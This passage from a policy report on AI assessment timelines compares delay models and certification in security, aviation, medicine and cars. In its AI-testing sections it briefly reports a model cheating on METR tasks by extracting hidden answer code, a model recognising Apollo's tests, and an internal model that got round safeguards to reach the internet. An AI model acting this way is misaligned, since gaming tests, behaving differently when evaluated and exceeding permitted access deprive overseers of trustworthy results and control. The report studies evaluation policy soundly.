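where τ (the Greek letter tau) is the average number of days such a search takes. If τ is 20, the assessor has a 39% chance of finding the flaw in the first ten days and, if it escapes, a 39% chance of finding it in the next ten.

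Let p be the probability of a flaw, H the harm that finding it would avert and c the daily cost of delay. The expected gain from waiting t days is

pH(1 − e^(−t/τ)) − ct

Each extra day of testing is less likely to uncover a flaw than the day before, but costs just as much. The best time to stop is when another day would cost as much as it is expected to save:

t = τ × ln(pH / cτ)

| | Slow search | Fast search |
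|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a flaw (τ) | 20 days | 5 days |
| Best length of wait | 32 days | 15 days |
| Chance of finding the flaw, if there is one | 80% | 95% |
| Expected gain after the cost of delay | $2.4 million | $4.0 million |

Automated testing halves the wait and still finds more problems. This is the best argument for it, and it holds even if thorough checks are worthwhile.

The estimate of harm doesn't have to be very accurate, because doubling it to $100 million adds only 14 days to the slow search and three or four to the fast one. Estimating τ is harder, because nobody knows how long a hidden flaw will take to find. An assessor could plant a few known flaws in a test copy and time how long the testers take to find them, though real flaws may be better hidden.

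If pH is smaller than cτ, the formula gives a negative number, so the maker shouldn't delay the launch. Suppose delay costs the maker of the customer-service agent $5,000 a day, and the worst likely result of a flaw is $20,000 of undeserved refunds. At a 10% chance, the expected harm is $2,000, less than the cost of half a day's delay. The company should still test the agent, but it could do so overnight or after launch. If a flaw could instead expose customer data and cause $2 million of harm, a fast search would justify a wait of about ten days.

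The company might not choose to wait that long, because it pays for the delay while other people suffer much of the harm. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, gives this split as a reason that evaluation is necessary and hard. In the slow-search example, a maker that expected to pay for only a fifth of the harm would have no financial reason to wait even a day. A regulator has the opposite bias, since it gets the blame for a disaster but doesn't lose sales to the delay.

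### Flaws that automated tests cannot find

The model is based on the assumption that the assessor will eventually find any flaw, but an automated test cannot find some flaws, however long it runs. For example, sending an agent hostile emails will not reveal that nobody at the company has the authority to switch it off.

Suppose automated tests can find only 60% of serious flaws, with a τ of 5 days, and the other 40% need human assessors, with a τ of 20 days. The table uses the other numbers from the first example and leaves out the assessors' fees.

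| | Automated tests only | Automated tests and human review, starting together |
|---|---|---|
| Best length of wait | 12 days | 19 or 20 days |
| Chance of finding the flaw, if there is one | 55% | 84% |
| Expected gain after the cost of delay | $2.1 million | $3.2 million |

Human review adds about a week and finds about two-thirds of the flaws that would otherwise reach customers. Running the automated tests for an extra week instead would find almost no more flaws, because they can never find more than 60% of flaws.

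A slow human review may still not be worth delaying a sale for. If its τ were 60 days, even the first day of waiting would avert only about $33,000 of expected harm and would cost $50,000. The company should then launch after the automated tests and let the reviewers continue. But if the flaw could do $500 million of harm, waiting about 114 days for the same review would be worthwhile. This supports compulsory assessment much more strongly for products such as the stadium face-recognition system, whose mistakes can get people arrested, than for an agent that can lose a few refunds.

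In the model, a day in a queue has a very different effect from a day of work. In the first example, the slow search had an expected gain of $2.4 million, equal to the cost of 48 days' delay. If the assessor couldn't start for 48 days, the delay would cancel the whole expected gain before anyone had examined the product.

### Security testing in 25 days

Certification of ordinary security products is the closest thing to a real trial comparing short and long checks. The long check is Common Criteria, an international standard under which a maker states what its product protects against and a laboratory checks the claim. Its seven assurance levels require increasing amounts of design documentation, testing and evidence about how the maker works. Certification at the middle levels has often taken many months or more than a year, with much of that time spent preparing documents.

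France introduced a shorter check, CSPN, in 2008, and Spain, the Netherlands and Germany later developed their own. All four are fixed-time evaluations, which set the evaluators' effort in advance. *Analysis and comparison of lightweight evaluation methodologies*, by Ruiz, the technology chief of a Spanish test laboratory, compares them.

| | CSPN (France) | LINCE (Spain) | BSPA (Netherlands) | BSZ (Germany) |
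|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic effort | 25 person-days | 25 person-days | 25 person-days | 25 person-days, adjusted by detailed rules |
| Extra effort | 10 days for cryptography | 5 days for each optional module | None | 10 days for cryptography |
| Calendar time | 8 weeks, recommended | 8 weeks, compulsory | 8 weeks, recommended | No limit |
| Review of source code | In some cases | Optional module | No | Only for cryptography |

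The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI (no relation to the British standards company), give a wider range of 15 to 60 person-days in *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products* (2022). The time depends on the product's complexity and the strength of the attacker it has to resist. The maker submits a description of about ten pages. The evaluators concentrate on the features that are most critical, most exposed or most likely to contain mistakes, and they revise their plan as they learn more. The maker can't change the product during the evaluation and has little contact with the evaluators.

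According to SGS, which performs LINCE evaluations, 80% of the work is testing security functions, looking for weaknesses and trying to exploit them, mostly from outside the product. If a product fails, its maker has six months to fix the problems without having to repeat the whole evaluation.

People carry out fixed-time evaluations, so these aren't automated audits. Eurosmart (2019), a paper from the European digital security industry, described a trend in Common Criteria towards "push-button" attack tests, which laboratories typically build from public lists of known weaknesses. Supporters valued these tests because they give consistent results, cost less and need less skill to run. They are unlikely to find new weaknesses, though, which is why evaluators in a fixed-time scheme choose their own attacks.

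A similar check would suit the customer-service agent. An evaluator might spend three days reading the company's claims and the agent's permissions, two days building a test copy and starting automated attacks, 15 days following up the most promising attacks by hand, and five days writing the report. Two people sharing this work could finish in under three weeks. The company ships an update every three weeks, so it would have to hold back one update at most, compared with two or three under an eight-week scheme.

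### What the certificates can and cannot tell us

The fixed-time schemes show that a government can put a firm limit on the evaluators' work. They help less in deciding whether a short check is good enough. Official lists of certificates leave out products that failed or whose makers gave up, so we can't calculate a pass rate from them. There also seems to be no good comparison of how many serious flaws people later found in products that passed short and long evaluations. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because makers tend to send smartcards and other high-risk products through the longer process.

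A long evaluation can miss a serious flaw. In 2024 the French security firm NinjaLab showed how someone with physical access to a popular type of security key could copy the secret inside it. The weakness was in software from the chip maker Infineon. By NinjaLab's count, it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels of attack testing. An attacker needs special equipment and has to open the device, so a 25-day check would almost certainly have missed the flaw too. The case is a reason not to trust any certificate completely, but it isn't a reason to prefer quick ones.

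The governments that run the short schemes don't treat them as full replacements. The *Evaluation Methodology for the National Essential Security Certification (LINCE)* from Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (CCN) limits LINCE to places with a basic or medium threat level and recommends methods such as Common Criteria where the threat is higher.

A limit on working time also does not guarantee a quick certificate. Twenty-five person-days is five weeks' work for one evaluator, or half that for two, but LANCOM Systems' *BSI Security Certification* describes a German fixed-time process "lasting several months" for one of its network gateways. A certificate also requires a finished application, an available laboratory and a government agency's review of the laboratory's report, and a delay at any of these stages lengthens the wait without any extra testing being done.

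The German scheme is also small. It began in 2021, and the certificate numbers in BSI's *Current certificates according to fixed-time cybersecurity certification (BSZ)* had reached only 15 by February 2025. A process that works for a few products a year might not work for thousands of AI agents.

### Algorithms in hours, modules in a queue

Cryptographic validation in the United States combines a very fast check with a very slow one. Companies usually need this validation to sell encryption products to federal agencies, and they get it through a programme that the American standards agency NIST runs with Canada.

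The fast check covers the algorithm. NIST's server sends the maker's software a set of inputs, the software encrypts them, and the server compares the results with the correct answers. A machine can do all of this because each input has a known correct output. The same method would work for the agent's payment code but not for its judgement, because an email about a broken kettle often has no known correct answer.

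The slow check covers the whole module, including how it stores keys and what it does when something fails. A private laboratory examines the module and sends a report to the government. Reports have at times waited more than a year for a review that takes a small fraction of that time.

Even a small shortage of reviewers can produce a long queue. Suppose makers submit 12 products a month and reviewers can finish 10. After two years, 48 products will be waiting, and a new arrival will wait almost five months. Shorter reviews would help, as would more reviewers. Hiring a fifth more would raise capacity to 12 a month, which would stop the queue from growing but not shrink it.

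The queue can also delay repairs, because a certificate covers a particular version. An agency that must use validated products may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate.

FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for American federal agencies, also had a reputation for being slow, with many approvals taking a year or more. FedRAMP 20x, which the government announced in March 2025, replaces much of the written description with evidence that software can collect and check. Under the old approach, an assessor might read the provider's policy on two-step login and look at screenshots from a few accounts, whereas software can check every account daily.

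The first 20x approvals came within months of the announcement, though they were for services that handle low-risk information. Automated checking works well for settings that are either on or off. Outside assessors still have to confirm that the software is checking the right accounts and that the provider hasn't left a risky server out of scope.

### Singapore's four levels

Singapore's cybersecurity agency introduced a label in 2020 for internet-connected devices such as cameras and smart locks. The maker chooses how thoroughly the device is checked, and the label shows buyers the level it chose.

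| Level | What the device has to pass | Who does the main check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic requirements, such as unique passwords and security updates | The maker declares it |
| 2 | Level 1, plus secure design and development | The maker declares it |
| 3 | Levels 1 and 2, plus analysis of the device's software | An approved laboratory |
| 4 | Levels 1 to 3, plus attacks by skilled testers | An approved laboratory |

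The label is voluntary for most devices, though home Wi-Fi routers must have one. A maker can therefore start selling a camera at level 1 and apply for level 4 later, so a thorough check doesn't have to delay the launch.

An AI product could have similar levels. At level 3, an outside laboratory would run automated attacks on it, and at level 4, human attackers would test it. The shop that buys the customer-service agent could decide whether level 3 was enough. But the shop's customers, whose addresses are at risk, would have no say and would probably never see the label. For products that mainly endanger people other than the buyer, a government would need to set a minimum level.

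### How long AI developers give outside testers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers took two months to discover some of its dangerous abilities. Those testers worked largely by hand, so today's automated attackers might find the same abilities much sooner. But newer models can do far more, so testers have more to look for.

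SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a check in late 2026 that has a precise timetable. SecureBio, an independent organisation, tested whether OpenAI's model could help someone misuse biology.

| Date | Event | Days since access began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access | 0 |
| 30 October | It reports its first findings | 4 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions | 11 |
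| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 18 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 22 |

Those four days were enough to find a weakness. OpenAI had given SecureBio a version without the outer filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, so that SecureBio could see whether the model itself would refuse. The new model refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the safety screening of DNA orders, where earlier models had refused every request. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all.

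The versions with full safeguards had blocked every request, so ordinary users probably wouldn't have got this help. The repair matters if someone gets past the outer filters or has permission to use the model without them. Getting a repaired version also took longer than finding the weakness. A timetable that allowed only for finding flaws would have left no time to fix this one.

Other testers get less time. Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, though more time might not have helped much, because the model so often recognised the tests.

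Results can also take longer to interpret than to produce. An assessor can run thousands of tasks overnight, but someone then has to check how the model passed them. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested it on a set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated those attempts. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

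These cases suggest that two or three weeks is enough to run good automated tests on one type of risk, fix an obvious weakness and test again. They don't show that it is enough for a full assessment. SecureBio examined biological risks and did not have to judge OpenAI's server security, its incident records or how it makes decisions.

### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would impose a much longer wait on the most advanced developers, though not before launch (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The aim is to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them.

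In a separate part of the plan, Amodei wants the government or licensed outsiders to test frontier models, with the power to block a model's release and to stop its training inside the company, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). This check would be compulsory before launch, but we can't tell from the 60 to 90 days how long it would take.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait, during which it will still let a new model work on safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

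If a developer trains a more advanced model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep each new model out of capability research for about 12% of the time it is the company's best model, a 60-day wait for half of that time and a 90-day wait for three-quarters. Research would slow by less than this, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Outsiders could carry out a fairly serious examination in 90 days, but audits at the higher AI Assurance Levels take years and would have to continue alongside the developer's work.

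Anthropic has also accepted a larger delay. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This supports the idea that a delay can make a product safer if people use the time to fix problems rather than wait in a queue.

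It is hard to measure how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Parekh reports that Amodei considers six weeks a lot when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Nolan reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has delayed training. It did so in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A rule that applied to all developers would reduce that disadvantage, because none would lose ground to a rival that skipped the wait.

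### Ways to shorten the wait

An assessment delays a launch only if it continues after the company is otherwise ready. SecureBio worked for 18 days, but OpenAI was probably still preparing the release for much of that time, so the true delay may have been close to zero. The company that sells the customer-service agent could also reduce its delay by letting an assessor read the agent's permissions and refund code while engineers are still working on the rest.

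An assessor who starts early risks examining a version that never goes on sale. METR's observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 came from a snapshot almost seven weeks older than the release. The assessor should therefore keep a few days at the end to repeat the most important attacks on the final version.

Some assessments repeat work that somebody else has already done. *FITCEM (EN 17640)*, from Ruiz's laboratory, jtsec, complains that a maker selling security products in both France and Spain needed two very similar certificates. France and Germany agreed in 2022 to recognise each other's certificates. EN 17640, a European standard for fixed-time evaluation, now gives the national schemes a common method. According to DIN's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2025), a draft amendment added "composition", which generally means assessing a product built from parts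 that already have their own assessments. The amended standard took effect in July 2026.

Composition, which means reusing the assessment of a shared component, would help companies that rent their language model. If a thorough assessment of the model costs $500,000 and 5,000 companies build on it, the cost is $100 per company. Each company's own assessors can then concentrate on the tools and instructions it has added, though they still have to test the whole product. If the shared assessment is wrong, the mistake will affect all 5,000 companies.

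Fiscal Solutions' *BSI Enables Faster Software Updates Without Recertification* describes a German pilot, due to start in February 2026, that certifies how a company develops its software. The company can then ship updates without having each one certified again. This approach would suit a product that changes every three weeks, as long as the updates are fairly routine. A good development process is weaker evidence of security when an update brings in a new language model, because the model may behave in ways that surprise even the engineers who chose it.

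OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra, giving it first to a limited set of organisations and planning to add all paying users over the following days. A few days may be enough to notice a crude fault, but not much more.

In the delay model, a staged release to a tenth of a company's customers recovers only about a tenth of the daily benefit while the rest wait. It recovers more when the first users gain unusually much, such as hospitals that can use a model to find security holes in their own computers. It also helps if these users find flaws that the assessor would have missed.

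The harm doesn't always shrink in proportion to the number of users. Releasing a product to a tenth of the shops will probably cause about a tenth of the undeserved refunds. But if one user can get a model to help with a biological weapon, releasing it to a tenth of the public may be nearly as dangerous as releasing it to everyone. In that case, the company has to know who the first users are, not just limit their number.

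## How aviation, medical devices and cars are approved

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars have had decades to decide how much checking a product needs before sale, and they have reached very different conclusions.

| Product | Who decides that it may go on sale | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| New type of airliner | A government regulator | 5 to 9 years |
| High-risk medical device, United States | A government regulator | 10 to 11 months |
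| Device similar to an existing one, United States | A government regulator | Under 5 months |
| Medical device, European Union | A notified body, for all but the lowest risks | Most often 13 to 18 months |
| Car, United States | The maker | None |
| Car, European Union | A national approval authority | No comparable figure |

The waiting times for medical devices start when the maker applies or signs a contract with the assessor. They exclude the time spent gathering evidence, which can be years if the device needs a clinical trial.

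### Aircraft

An American aircraft maker needs two main approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA): a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the factory that will build copies of it. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes a seven-phase process that starts with a briefing on the new aircraft and ends with both certificates.

The aircraft maker runs most of the tests. FAA engineers and test pilots review the results and fly some tests themselves. Some of the maker's own employees also check work on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

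According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, a new aircraft type can take five to nine years to certify, and an amended version of an existing one typically takes three to five. Europe's regulator, EASA, sets a five-year period for certifying a large aircraft, which it can extend. EASA's *Aircraft certification* explains that European and American authorities validate each other's certificates, so a maker certified by one doesn't have to start again with the other.

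An aircraft maker and the FAA agree early on which rules the design has to meet. If the aircraft has a new feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA can write "special conditions" for it without waiting for a new law, but the process is slow. FLYING's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports that the FAA wants to update its standards so that makers need fewer special conditions and exemptions.

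### Aircraft software and DO-178C

DO-178C is the usual standard for aircraft software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to satisfy the rules. A maker that chooses it has to follow it in full.

Engineers first work out how a software failure would affect the aircraft. The severity of that effect determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the maker has to meet. The counts for Levels A to C in the table come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software.

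| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | A few |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Other published versions give 30, 18 and 5 in the last column. By either count, higher severity mainly increases the number of objectives that need an independent check. Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, but at least four times as many that need such a check. "Independent" here means someone other than the author checks the work. That person may have the same employer, so this is still first-party assessment under the ISO/IEC definitions.

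Some objectives concern how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose the refund code in the customer-service agent pays only if the order is real, the amount is no more than $200 and the customer hasn't already had a refund.

- At Level C, the tests have to run every line, which might take one or two tests.
- At Level B, they also have to make the decision come out both ways. One valid request and one fake order would do.
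- At Level A, they have to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. This takes four tests: one in which everything is in order, and three in which one condition fails.

If a programmer mistyped the check for earlier refunds so that it never blocked anything, the four tests at Level A would catch the mistake, but the two at Level B could miss it.

A language model has no such conditions to test. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and an engineer can't trace any of them back to a requirement. DO-178C could therefore work well for the agent's refund code, but most of the standard's objectives make little sense for the model that reads the emails.

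Aviation regulators rely largely on evidence of how engineers designed, wrote and checked software, because the safety targets are too strict to test directly. A catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion flight hours without a failure to support that figure, or about 342,000 years with one aircraft. This supports the case for having assessors examine an AI developer's methods as well as its product. But aviation engineers have good reason to believe that their methods produce reliable code, and nobody yet has similar evidence about methods of training language models.

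The FAA doesn't necessarily examine all this evidence. Its guidance lets it skip the software review on some projects, though the maker must still produce the records and hand them over on request.

A maker that changes approved software must carry out a change impact analysis to identify what the change could affect and which checks to repeat. A maker reusing old software in a new aircraft must also review the software's service history and plan fixes for any known safety problems. Software that mechanics can load into an installed computer needs a part number they can verify afterwards and protection against someone starting the loading in flight. Larger changes to the aircraft need an amended or supplemental type certificate, as the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* describes.

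After an aircraft is sold, airlines report faults, and the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive that requires every operator to make a repair by a deadline. A separate agency investigates accidents and publishes its findings, so one crash can lead to changes across the industry.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices through three main routes. In each, the maker does the testing and the FDA judges the evidence.

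| Route | Kind of device | Main evidence | Days with the FDA | Days with the maker | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to one already on sale | A comparison with that device, laboratory tests and sometimes clinical data | 75 | 69 | 144 |
| De Novo | New in kind, with low or moderate risk | Evidence that specific controls can keep its risks acceptable | 121 | 126 | 248 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Usually clinical trials, plus a review of how the maker builds the device | 171 | 149 | 320 |

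These are rounded averages for applications submitted in the year to September 2024, from the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The last row excludes the three applications that needed an outside panel of experts.

Device makers account for nearly half of the total time, mostly because the FDA stops its clock while they answer its questions. About 83% of the 510(k) applications that the FDA accepted for review were cleared, compared with 40% for De Novo. The FDA's own clearance rate for 510(k) is 95%, but it excludes applications that makers withdrew or abandoned.

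The FDA aims to decide most premarket approval applications within 180 days of its own review time, and the middle 60% of decisions took between 175 and 180 days. The deadline prevents very long reviews, but it also seems to prevent quick ones. If an AI regulator set a 60-day limit, most assessments would probably take nearly 60 days.

Average waits can be misleading. MedTech Dive (2026) reported an analyst's estimate that premarket approval took 599 days on average in the first half of 2026, almost twice the figure in the table. That estimate appears to count devices by the date of approval. It covers only 23 devices, and a few very slow ones raised the average. The FDA's average for applications submitted since October 2025 is 181 days, but 49 of those 55 applications were still waiting in June 2026, and the slow ones will raise the average later. To measure how long its checks take, a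 regulator should follow all the applications from one period until nearly all have a decision.

Under the 510(k) route, each new device needs to match one already on sale, which may itself have been compared with an earlier one. Small differences can add up, which is a weakness for fast-changing products. Suppose a rule allowed each version of the customer-service agent to be up to 10% easier to attack than the previous one. After ten updates, the agent could be 2.6 times as easy to attack as the original, even though every version had passed. An assessor should therefore compare each version with a fixed pass mark as well as with its predecessor.

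### Change plans for AI devices

The FDA has cleared well over a thousand devices that use AI, many of them for reading medical scans. Manufacturers often want to retrain these devices on new data, and a five-month review of each version would discourage improvements. Since December 2022, American law has let a manufacturer include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

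The FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for two new brands of scanner. The plan could require every new version to detect at least 92% of strokes on a test set that the engineers never use for training, with no drop of more than two percentage points for any age group. The maker couldn't use the plan to release a version that missed either target, or to add a new purpose such as detecting tumours.

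A plan like this needs a measurable result. Doctors can usually establish whether a patient had a stroke, so the maker can build a test set with known answers. The customer-service agent's maker could set similar limits for wrongful refunds or leaked addresses, but would find it harder to define one for "unhelpful or manipulative replies".

Since 2023, the FDA has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, along with a list of the device's software components. The FDA doesn't usually need to review a change that only strengthens security, so a hospital can get an urgent patch without waiting for another approval. This answers the objection that compulsory checks before launch would delay urgent patches.

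After a medical device is approved, its maker must still report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, and the FDA can press for a recall or, in serious cases, order one.

### European notified bodies and their queues

Critics of conformity assessment often point to the queues for medical devices in Europe. The EU's current device law, which took effect in 2021, requires more evidence than the old one, and makers had to get many existing devices certified again.

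The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 52 notified bodies for these devices. By the end of February 2026, they had received about 31,900 applications and issued about 18,000 certificates. These totals include changes to existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates, so the difference between the totals isn't the number of pending applications.

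The table shows how long a new certificate took after the maker and the notified body had signed a contract.

| Time to a new certificate | Share of bodies, quality system only | Share of bodies, quality system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% |
| 6 to 12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13 to 18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19 to 24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of notified bodies, not of certificates, so small and large bodies count equally. Signing the contract took less than two months in 65% of cases, but more than six months in about one in 18.

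The survey gives limited support to the simplest explanation for these waits, a shortage of assessors. Notified bodies cited a lack of resources for only 30 of 524 recorded refusals. More often, the device was outside the body's area of competence or the application was incomplete. Only 14 of the 52 bodies reported that more than half of their applications were complete. In the previous round of the survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of the 52 were accepting new clients, and 48 had clients who asked to submit their technical files late. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary from a Portuguese innovation institute, reports that manufacturers accounted for 58% of the process time on average.

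These answers come from the notified bodies, which have a reason to blame their clients. If most applicants submit incomplete files, the requirements may also be hard to understand. About 90% of notified bodies' clients are small or medium-sized companies, so the people preparing these files often have little help. Still, the survey suggests that hiring more assessors would not remove the delay. Clear instructions and an early conversation about what a file should contain might help as much. This matters for AI because its technical standards are late and few makers have been through an assessment.

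The stricter law has also reduced the supply of devices. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* cites a study for the European Commission in which more than half of medical device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules. We can't tell from this how much patients lost, because a discontinued product might have been an outdated device that nobody missed or a rarely used heart catheter for babies that had no substitute.

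The EU has responded with Regulation (EU) 2026/977, which sets maximum times for notified bodies' work for the first time, according to the *EU MDR & IVDR Update* from I3CGlobal, a consultancy that helps manufacturers with certification. If the FDA's experience is a guide, these limits should shorten the longest waits but won't necessarily make short waits common.

### Cars in the United States

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet safety standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency instead selects some models each year, buys them from ordinary dealers and has independent laboratories test them. It buys from dealers to test what customers would get, which makes it harder for a maker to submit a specially prepared car.

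NHTSA publishes step-by-step test procedures, so carmakers know what to expect. But it warns that passing those tests doesn't guarantee that a car meets the standard, and advises carmakers to test more strictly than it does. This discourages them from designing a car only to pass the test.

If a car appears to fail a test, the maker can inspect it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. NHTSA may then tell the maker it should recall the cars. If the maker refuses, the agency can hold a public hearing and issue a final decision. Companies therefore have a clear way to dispute a result, which the White House's unpublished framework for AI models apparently lacks.

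Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work, given the record of that approach in other industries. Car regulation partly supports this view, since NHTSA doesn't simply trust manufacturers. But it also shows that a government can allow self-certification if it later tests real products and can require manufacturers to repair faulty ones.

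Self-certification works best when the standards are precise. NHTSA has had decades to write its standards, the first of which, on seat belts, took effect in March 1967. Seat belts suit a precise standard because an engineer can measure how much force a belt withstands. New designs can still be hard to test. NHTSA (2020) considered vehicles whose design prevents the agency from running its own tests. For example, a test that begins with turning the steering wheel won't work on a car without one. NHTSA said that makers don't have to design vehicles to suit its tests, but the vehicles still have to meet the standards.

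### Cars in Europe

In the EU, a carmaker must get each type of car approved before selling it. It submits a representative vehicle to a national authority, and a laboratory chosen by the authority runs or witnesses the tests. Approval in one EU country is valid in all the others. The authority also checks that the factory can keep producing cars that match the approved type. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the EU added checks on cars already on the market and gave the Commission power to test cars and fine carmakers.

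Two United Nations regulations extend this system to security and software. The EU has applied both to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. They are probably the closest existing model for approving an AI product that people may attack and that changes after sale.

**UN Regulation 155** covers the cybersecurity of cars. An authority or its laboratory first assesses how the maker identifies threats, tests its defences and responds to attacks. A maker that passes gets a certificate valid for up to three years. For each type of car, the maker must then show that it has assessed the risks and dealt with them, and the authority tests some of the defences. After sale, the maker must watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

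**UN Regulation 156** covers software updates. The carmaker needs a certified process for managing them and has to check before each release whether the update affects anything the authority approved. A new navigation map normally doesn't, but a change to the braking software might. If it does, the carmaker needs the authority's agreement before sending it out. An identification number links each approved system to its software versions, so an inspector can check whether the software in a car on the road matches its approval.

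In 2024, Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU because redesigning its ageing electronics to meet these cybersecurity rules wasn't worth the cost. The decision reduced drivers' choice but also removed a less well-protected design from sale.

### How AI products differ

Aviation, medicine and the car industry have three advantages that general-purpose AI mostly lacks. Their products have a fairly stable specification. Engineers know many of the ways these products fail, such as metal fatigue or a leaking brake line, and decades of accidents and fault reports show how often each failure occurs. By contrast, a general-purpose model can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus, and no specification covers everything its users may ask for.

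The comparison is weaker still because attackers, unlike mechanical faults, can adapt to inspection. A thief who learns how an assessor tests the customer-service agent can try something else. Most aviation and medical safety data come from accidents and faults, so they are of limited use in estimating the risk of a deliberate attack. Regulation 155 is more relevant because it is based on the assumption that attackers will adapt and that the maker has to keep watching for them.

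The gap is smaller for AI with a narrow purpose. Software that looks for strokes has a specification, a measurable error rate and doctors who can report its mistakes. A car that receives new driving software every month changes almost as often as many AI products, and European authorities already have a way to approve it. The customer-service agent is somewhere in between, because its refund tool has a narrow job and clear failures, but its conversations with customers have neither.

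### How much of the safety is due to approval

Certification has probably helped make flying extremely safe, but so have accident investigation, pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and the threat of lawsuits. The same types of aircraft fly all over the world, so type certificates can't explain why accident rates are several times higher in some regions than in others. Aviation's safety record therefore doesn't show that a similar approval process would make AI products safe.

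We can also learn almost nothing from road death rates about whether European type approval works better than American self-certification. In 2023, Americans were more than twice as likely as people in the EU to die on the roads. But Americans drive much further, often in larger vehicles, and the two places have different roads, speed limits and drink-driving laws.

For an AI product, the equivalents of pilot training and maintenance would include the shop keeping its refund cap low, staff reading the agent's logs and the company responding quickly to reports of an attack. A certificate would do little to protect a shop if none of this happened.

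### What AI regulators could borrow

Some features of these systems would suit AI products with little change. The most useful is probably aviation's practice of matching the amount of checking to the worst likely failure. The level of checking would have to be set for each use as well as for the underlying model, because the same rented model could draft a birthday message in one product and approve refunds in another. An agent that drafts replies for a person to send might need only the maker's own tests, while the stadium face-recognition system would need an outside assessor.

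An assessor could cheaply copy NHTSA's practice of buying cars from dealers by opening an ordinary account under another name and attacking the agent that paying customers use. A dishonest company might still recognise the account, but cheating would take more care than handing over a prepared test copy. Change plans and Regulation 156's rule on updates would also suit a product that changes every three weeks.

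Other features of these approval systems would transfer badly to AI. Developers would release several generations of language models during a five-year type certification. Level A coverage tests have no clear equivalent for a model's weights, and comparison with an older product is weak evidence when the new version can use tools that the old one couldn't. For most AI products, nobody could collect enough evidence to show that they met a target such as one failure in a billion.

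Incident data would be useful for assessing AI products too, but someone has to collect it first. Airlines and medical device makers are legally required to report certain failures, including some that never reach the news. If companies that sell AI agents had to report every serious data leak or unauthorised payment, with the version and tools involved, assessors could learn within a few years which failures are common and which tests predict them.

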